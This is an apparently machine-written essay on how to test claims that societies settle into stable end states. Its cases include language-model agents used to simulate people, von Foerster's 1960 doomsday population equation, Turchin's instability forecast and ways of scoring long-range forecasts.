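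The poor results when states attack weaker neighbours are harder to interpret. This rule seems more realistic than attacking at random, but it makes large states spread almost everywhere, including places where they were historically rare. Ancient rulers may have chosen their wars for reasons unrelated to their neighbours' strength. But if the new version kept parameters tuned for random attacks, the comparison was biased against it.

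James Bennett extended this approach in a 2016 model that added population pressure and internal collapse. Madge and colleagues say that it reproduces the total area and population of large states well. *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories* describes his newer model, which covers the same 3,000 years as the 2013 simulation and combines several theories to predict the number, location, size and population of states. When models with different mechanisms both match parts of the record, historians need to find a fact that the models predict differently.

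### Language models as simulated people

In the models above, people follow a few fixed rules. Some researchers now replace the rules with language models that play individual people. Emergence World studied AI agents themselves, but researchers who use such agents to simulate human society have to show that the agents behave like humans.

In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, residents from two groups live on a grid, and anyone with too few neighbours from their own group moves. The groups usually end up living apart, even if everybody is content to be in a local minority. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reran this and nine other classic models with three language models making the decisions. Each run's score measured how closely its outcomes matched the average outcomes under the original rules, with 1 as a perfect match. Separate runs of the original rules averaged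 0.911 rather than 1 because chance makes them differ. The language models averaged between 0.885 and 0.900.

In the Schelling test, residents whose prompts gave only the neighbourhood statistics used by the rule were all satisfied by step 12. When the prompts also mentioned the cost of moving and each resident's patience, the residents took 18 steps to reach the same segregated pattern.

These are good results for the software, but they compare it with a set of rules, not with human behaviour. A language model that is told how many of its neighbours are similar, and must choose whether to move, has a task very close to Schelling's rule. Its training data probably included descriptions of his model too. Edmonds and Gershenson point out that Schelling's model was not directly connected to measured data. It was valuable as a counterexample to the belief that segregation must come from strong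 prejudice, and it doesn't become a forecast because a language model reproduces its results.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also ran a perturbation test on a simulation of Chicago as it was in 2010, with 19,235 households created from census data and spread over 781 districts. They measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, which is the share of either group that would have to move for the two groups to be evenly spread. The index between Black and White residents started at 0.835. Moving 15% of households at random lowered it to 0.716, and after 15 steps of decisions by a language model it had risen to 0.782, recovering a little over half of the drop.

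The recovery does not by itself show that the census pattern is an attractor, because the program also limited how many households could move, how many could enter a district, and how concentrated each group could become. When the researchers removed the mobility limits in part of the city, segregation rose beyond the census level. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues say, the households' preferences therefore determined only the direction of change, while the limits determined where it stopped. Starting some runs above the census level would show whether segregation also falls towards it. A simple Schelling rule in which households moved to the best available district reached 0.788, so the language model added nothing on this one measure. It did, however, match the figures for Hispanic and Asian residents better than the rules did overall.

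A language model's training data also includes the history that it is supposed to reproduce. Suppose a model simulates the Roman senate debating the crises of the first century BCE 100 times, and the Republic falls in 90 runs. The Republic may have been doomed, or the model may be repeating the outcome from its training data. Changing the names and dates would help only if the model can't still identify the events, which researchers can check by asking it to name the source. They could also remove something that historians consider essential to the fall, such as the generals' private armies. If the Republic still fell in 90 runs, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

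Holding back some of the data for testing doesn't solve this problem by itself. In another case study, Zhang, Lin and colleagues report simulations of online opinion about the MeToo movement, abortion rights and Black Lives Matter. The researchers set the parameters using one week of each movement and tested them on another. That is a good way to test the parameters, but all three movements were widely discussed long before 2026, so the language model's training data could have included material about the test weeks too.

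Accuracy can also mislead when nearly everyone agrees. For MeToo, the simulated users took the same stance as the real ones 96.8% of the time, but their F1 score, which allows for rare opinions, was only 0.340. If 97% of real users held the same stance out of three possible ones, a program that gave everyone that stance would be 97% accurate and have an F1 score of about 0.33, assuming F1 counts the three stances equally.

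The cleanest test of a model uses events that happened after its training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe such a test for simulated American households, whose survey answers generate a monthly index of consumer confidence. The main test covers 75 months, but only three further months fall after the model's knowledge cutoff. New data for this index arrive every month, whereas testing a simulated political order this way would take centuries. For older history, researchers could train a model only on texts written before the events, if enough of those texts survive.

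Long simulations can also make an attractor appear where none exists. In many simulators, a language model summarises the public mood, the agents read the summary, and their replies form the next one. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) proves that if agents lean towards the majority by an average of η per step and the summary's error is at most ε, the majority's expected share grows by at least η − ε per step once outside news stops. If η is one percentage point and the summaries are accurate, a 55% majority becomes unanimous after about 45 steps.

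Real people may follow the majority too, so the growth isn't necessarily false. But when Zhang, Ai and colleagues compared an earlier simulator of this kind with real online events, its results drifted away from the data and didn't reproduce reversals of opinion. Their own version, which also tracks how close people are to changing their minds, reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one measure of the error, by 75% in long runs and by 67% in reversals. The 100 simulated users in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* also consulted an authority that summarised everyone's opinions, and this may have caused part of their move to the extremes.

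Reviews have found that many researchers never make such comparisons. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg concluded in 2025 that simulations using language models were still poorly validated, and that many studies judged them only by whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable. They also argued that language models could make the old problems of simulation worse, because it is hard to see why an agent made a decision. Zhang, Lin and colleagues' 2026 survey of platforms suggests some progress. Of the 11 earlier platforms they list, four aimed to match real data, while the others aimed to reproduce known behaviour, general economic patterns or previous studies.

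### An order of checks for a simulated attractor

It makes sense to begin with the cheap checks, because a model that fails one of them isn't worth testing further.

1. **Check the program.** Shorten the time step, and have someone else write the code again from the published description. The attractor should still appear.
2. **Push the model.** Start runs on both sides of the supposed attractor and disturb some of them after they settle. Repeat this without any caps or limits that could be holding the model in place.
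3. **Test the fitting procedure.** Generate artificial data from known parameter values, including some for which the model has no attractor, and see whether the procedure can tell the difference.
4. **Run every version that fits.** Continue all the parameter sets and rival mechanisms that match the data about equally well. If some collapse and others level off, the data don't favour either ending.
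5. **Predict something new.** Fix the parameters, then predict facts that played no part in choosing them, such as how long states last. Compare the errors with those of a simple forecast, such as no change. With language models, use events from after their training, or histories they can't recognise.
6. **Look for evidence from beyond the turning point.** If a model has a collapse in it, test the relationships that cause the collapse on places that have already been through one.

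## Forecasts whose dates have passed

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an equation in *Science* under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The equation fitted nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted the next thirty years fairly well. A month before the 2026 date, the actual population was around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

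### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded. The simplest such rule is dN/dt = (a − bN)N, where N is the number of individuals. Under this rule N settles at a/b from any positive starting point, so a/b is an attractor. Fruit flies in milk bottles behave roughly like this. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people might do the opposite, because they can communicate and cooperate against hunger and other dangers. A larger population would then grow faster per person. If the growth rate per person is proportional to N, the rule becomes

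dN/dt = aN²

It is easiest to solve this by following 1/N, which changes at the rate −(1/N²)(dN/dt) = −a. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero at some date t₀, which gives

N = 1 / [a(t₀ − t)]

This curve is a hyperbola. The population doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and N becomes infinite at t₀. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long and N remains finite at every date.

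The team fitted a slightly more general version, N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They found t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. Because k was so close to 1, the simple rule was nearly right for their data. The fitted curve typically differed from an estimate by about 7%.

The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke and points to the margin of five and a half years either way. That margin covers only errors in the constants, not the possibility that the equation itself was wrong.

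### When it failed

The table compares the equation, with the constants above, with current United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | −7% |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | −11% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | −4% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | +14% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | +263% |

For three decades the equation's predictions were too low. *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 article in *Science* by the systems scientist Umpleby, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The predictions overtook the real population around 1993, and the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs interviewed, says they began to lose accuracy at about that time. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994, but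 current UN estimates put the two about level by then.

The growth rate showed that the theory's central assumption had failed long before the total population did. Under the equation, population grows at 0.99/(t₀ − t) a year, which is 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. The real rate peaked at about 2.2% in the mid-1960s, dropped below the equation's rate during the 1970s, and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1990. But the rapid growth of the 1960s had put the population so far ahead of the equation's curve that the curve took well over a decade to catch up.

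The doubling times show the same thing. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives 1805, 1926, 1974 and 2022 as the years in which the population reached 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion. The first doubling took 121 years and the second took 48. On a hyperbola the third should have taken about 24 years, but it also took 48.

Assuming that the average growth of the 1950s would continue, at about 1.9% a year on today's estimates, would have produced better predictions than the equation did: 5.3 billion people in 1990, 6.4 billion in 2000 and 9.3 billion in 2020. UN demographers, who made separate assumptions about births and deaths, published a central projection in 1958 of about 6.3 billion for 2000, which was only 2% too high. The equation's advantage was that it described twenty centuries with three numbers, which neither of these methods attempted.

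Even that advantage looks smaller now. The 1960 paper claimed that Charlemagne, with the population evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used newer estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and found hyperbolic growth only from about 1700. In Charlemagne's time, growth was slower and implied no particular date for doomsday.

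### Whether anyone refuted it

The paper's subtitle makes the prediction depend on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia". In 1962 the three returned to the subject in "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". By a projection, demographers usually mean a conditional statement of what will follow if certain rates or patterns continue. A forecast is a statement of what is most likely to happen, so the forecaster also takes responsibility for the assumptions.

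No census could refute the doomsday equation as a projection, because it is only arithmetic. If 1/N keeps falling by the same amount every year, it reaches zero. In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* made the forecast conditional on humanity avoiding a large-scale disaster such as nuclear war, setting up a cooperative world society, finding an unlimited food supply and continuing to grow at an ever-quickening rate. There has been no nuclear war, and food production has grown faster than population, although Hart notes that more than 783 million people still go hungry. A determined defender could blame the forecast's failure on the lack of a cooperative world society. But the last condition is almost the same as the conclusion, so the forecast adds very little information.

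Von Foerster and his colleagues made claims about the world as well as doing arithmetic. They wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and they concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations. The claim about food has held up fairly well so far. They also proposed that a larger population grows faster per person because it cooperates better. This is false as a general rule, because since the 1960s population has more than doubled while its growth rate has more than halved.

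*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) replies to an article in *Science* by Javier Birchenall on the equation's successes and eventual failure. Rocha, who had discussed von Foerster's paper with him, says it was tongue-in-cheek. He thinks von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolation fails in complex systems because they regulate themselves, and that people should act before scarcity stopped population growth. Von Foerster's paper supports much of this. It also runs the curve backwards to find the first human, and dates this "Adam" to 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

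If we read the whole paper this way, however, no outcome could count against it. Continued acceleration would have confirmed the equation and a slowdown confirms the point about self-regulation, so the paper deserves no credit for predicting either.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, but the paper also proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to bring families down to just over two children. Hart reports that women now have 2.2 children on average, compared with five in 1960, and that the birth rate has halved. No world authority set that target. It is too early to say that fertility has settled near two, because it is still falling and the British figure is already 1.4.

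### Successors to the equation

Yakovenko's fit to the data since 1700 again has a singularity, in 2030. To account for the slowdown in this century, he changes the curve to

N = C / √[(t₀ − t)² + τ²]

which is the old hyperbola when τ is zero. With τ at 32 years, the infinity becomes a peak in 2030. This is a proper forecast, and it will soon face a test. On this curve the population in 2030 is less than 1% above its 2026 level, whereas it would be over 3% higher if it continued to grow by about 70 million a year. The best estimates that Hart cites put the peak much later this century, at 10.3 billion.

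Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, propose the rule dN/dt = (N/τ)e^(KN) for a population N, which approximates hyperbolic, exponential or levelling growth, depending on K. A positive K leads to a population explosion at a finite date, perhaps as early as 2053. They find that K changed from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970. The equation does not explain the change, so nobody could have used it in 1960 to predict the slowdown. Their most alarming result, a halving of the population by 2064, comes from adding a limit of 2 billion people that takes effect immediately. The world already has four times that many people, so most of the fall follows from that assumption.

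The economist Michael Kremer explained the hyperbola better in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, each person has some chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Better technology feeds more people, who then invent more. If population keeps up with what technology can support, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, as in the 1960 equation.

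Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated about 12,000 years ago. By 1500, the connected lands of Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, where the people had died out. Their land areas follow the same order, and their early populations probably did too. The chance of five places matching this order by luck is 1 in 120, but the larger areas also had more kinds of crops and animals, which could also explain the order. In Kremer's full model, population growth can fall once people become rich enough, so the slowdown after the 1960s doesn't refute it.

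David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a related equation, with random shocks, to estimates of world economic output over 12,000 years. Its median date for infinite output is 2047, which Roodman takes as a sign that the model leaves something out. In the fitted equation, the growth rate rises roughly as output to the power 0.55. Without the random shocks, an economy 21 years from infinite output would grow at 1/(0.55 × 21), or about 9% a year. World output is growing at about 3%, so this curve has the same problem that the population curve had by the late 1970s.

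The failure of the 1960 equation doesn't show that growth can never accelerate again. Population growth slowed because richer families had fewer children, which broke the link between more output and more inventors. Some economists argue that AI could restore this link, since a company can spend its income on more artificial researchers without waiting for children to grow up. Researchers can test this mechanism directly by measuring how much research the extra AI systems produce. Twelve thousand years of output figures can't settle the question, just as World3's fit to the years of growth couldn't test the collapse it forecast.

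### Turchin's forecast for 2020

In 2010 *Nature* asked experts what the next decade would bring. Peter Turchin, later a founder of Seshat, replied in a short letter that political instability would probably grow in the United States and western Europe. He pointed to stagnant or falling wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, too many graduates with advanced degrees, and rising public debt. He also said that American instability had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020. The forecast was conditional, because he thought governments could avert the trouble by acting on its causes.

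His theory treats instability as the product of three pressures:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP is the potential for mass unrest, which rises as living standards fall. EMP measures competition within the elite for too few positions, and SFD measures the weakness of the state's finances. Because the three are multiplied, a country with two severe problems may stay calm if the third is close to zero. Turchin published detailed calculations for the United States after the letter.

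Turchin and Andrey Korotayev assessed the forecast in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020). They used an international archive's counts of political events reported in newspapers and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased greatly in the United States, Britain and several other large western European countries. The published forecast had already given the direction, places and decade, which is more than most theorists of history have done. The letter didn't specify which events to count or how large the increase had to be, so Turchin and Korotayev, who developed the theory, chose both after seeing much of the decade.

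One success of this kind should change our minds only a little. Suppose we gave the theory a 10% chance of being right in 2010, and expected unrest to rise with 90% probability if it was right and 50% if it wasn't. The 50% is reasonable because a severe financial crisis had just put millions out of work. Once unrest has risen, the theory's probability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.45), or 17%. It would take about eight independent successes like this to raise it from 10% to above 90%.

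The evidence for a fifty-year cycle is even weaker. Three peaks provide only two intervals, and there is no comparable American peak around 1820 in Turchin's historical data. If unrest is cyclical, it should also fall again, but an increase in one decade is equally compatible with a steady rise. A better test would be to specify now how far, and by when, each of the three pressures must fall before unrest declines, and then apply the same rule to countries Turchin didn't use to develop the theory.

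### Scoring forecasts over decades

In *The Future Has No Data*, Gilman argues that population projections more than about a generation ahead are ideological documents rather than scientific forecasts. The UN's 1958 figure for 2000 suggests that this claim is too sweeping. But demographers have an unusual advantage, because many of the next generation's parents are already alive and most people have children within a fairly narrow range of ages. Nobody has comparable information about political institutions in 2070.

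In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions covered things that rarely change, mainly whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether their borders would move. The results show that some forecasting skill can last for decades, but only on some questions. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

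These forecasts are hard to score because the events are rare. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose 2 of 50 countries acquire nuclear weapons. Somebody who gives every country a probability of zero scores 0.04, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any country. A specialist who gives 40% to five countries, including the right two, and 1% to the rest scores 0.024. The difference between the two scores is the evidence of skill, and it comes from only two events. Forecasts about borders have a further problem, because the end of the Soviet Union moved many borders at once and is closer to one event than to fifteen.

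The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered still longer periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and 80 experts. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert on the relevant risks put it at 6%. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap.

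The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. This method encourages people to take the task seriously and to understand the other side. But it can't detect an error that everyone shares, because a forecaster who notices the error earns more by predicting that others will make it.

In 2025 the institute scored 38 short-term questions whose dates had passed. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. An AI did so that July. Across all the scored questions, however, the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy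 and how likely they thought extinction was, so there was little reason to prefer either the 1% or the 6% estimate of extinction.

### Why near questions are poor stand-ins for far ones

We would learn almost nothing about extinction risk from surviving three years, even if everyone's forecasts were perfect. A 6% risk spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 0.24% in the first three years, and a 1% risk is about 0.04%. People who hold either view expect humanity to survive those years, so its survival shifts the odds between the two views by only 0.2%. Most attractor claims are hard to test for the same reason, since someone who expects a world government in 2300 may make the same predictions for 2030 as someone who doesn't.

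Short-term forecasts also require a different skill from long-term ones. Over three years most trends continue, so a careful person who knows the current figures and usual rates of change will do well. Over a century, the result may depend on whether some relationship breaks, as the one between population and growth did. In 1990 Von Foerster's equation had been fairly accurate for thirty years, but in 2020 it was wrong by a factor of 3.6. Forecasters also learn from their errors, but someone who makes 25-year forecasts sees the results perhaps twice in a career.

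A question about the near future is useful if the rival theories disagree about it and the answer bears on the distant outcome. Suppose an event by 2035 has a 60% chance under one theory and a 20% chance under another. If it happens, the odds shift threefold towards the first theory, far more than three years of survival could shift them. The forecast still has to follow from the part of the theory that concerns the distant future. Accurate forecasts of AI exam scores, for instance, are little evidence about whether an AI-run government would keep its original goals for a thousand years. Repeated tests of whether AI systems keep their goals after retraining would be much more relevant.

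### What to write down in advance

The five details set out earlier, in answer to Popper's complaint about prophecies, make an attractor claim testable. To make it a forecast that others can score, its author must also give a probability and rules for judging it. The example below is a forecast, with all figures invented, that world fertility will settle near the level at which each generation replaces itself.

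| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variable and source | Average children per woman worldwide, from the UN's latest estimates |
| State and dates | Between 1.9 and 2.3 from 2060 to 2100 |
| Push and recovery | After a shock of up to 0.3 children in either direction, back in range within 20 years |
| Probability | 25% |
| Condition | No disaster kills a tenth of humanity before 2100 (probability 95%) |
| Early test | By 2040, fertility has risen in most countries now below 1.5 (probability 35%) |
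| Simple forecast to beat | The decline since 2000 continues, giving about 1.5 in 2060 |
| Judge | Two demographers, one chosen by a critic of the claim |

The early test matters most because it concerns whether fertility returns to replacement level after falling below it. If it does, countries that are far below that level should start to recover. A world average of 2.1 in 2040 would be much weaker evidence, since fertility could pass through that value on its way down.

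Giving the condition its own probability keeps the author from using it as an excuse. If a disaster kills a tenth of humanity, the fertility forecast lapses, but the author still loses points for thinking a disaster unlikely. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave no probability that population would keep growing as it had, which is why people could still argue in November 2026 about what they had predicted.

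The author should also say what happens if the UN changes its definitions or stops publishing, and should leave the original entry unchanged when revising the forecast. A public register would need to keep every entry, including those whose authors have lost interest. Otherwise we would hear mostly about the forecasts that came true, which is selection on the outcome again.
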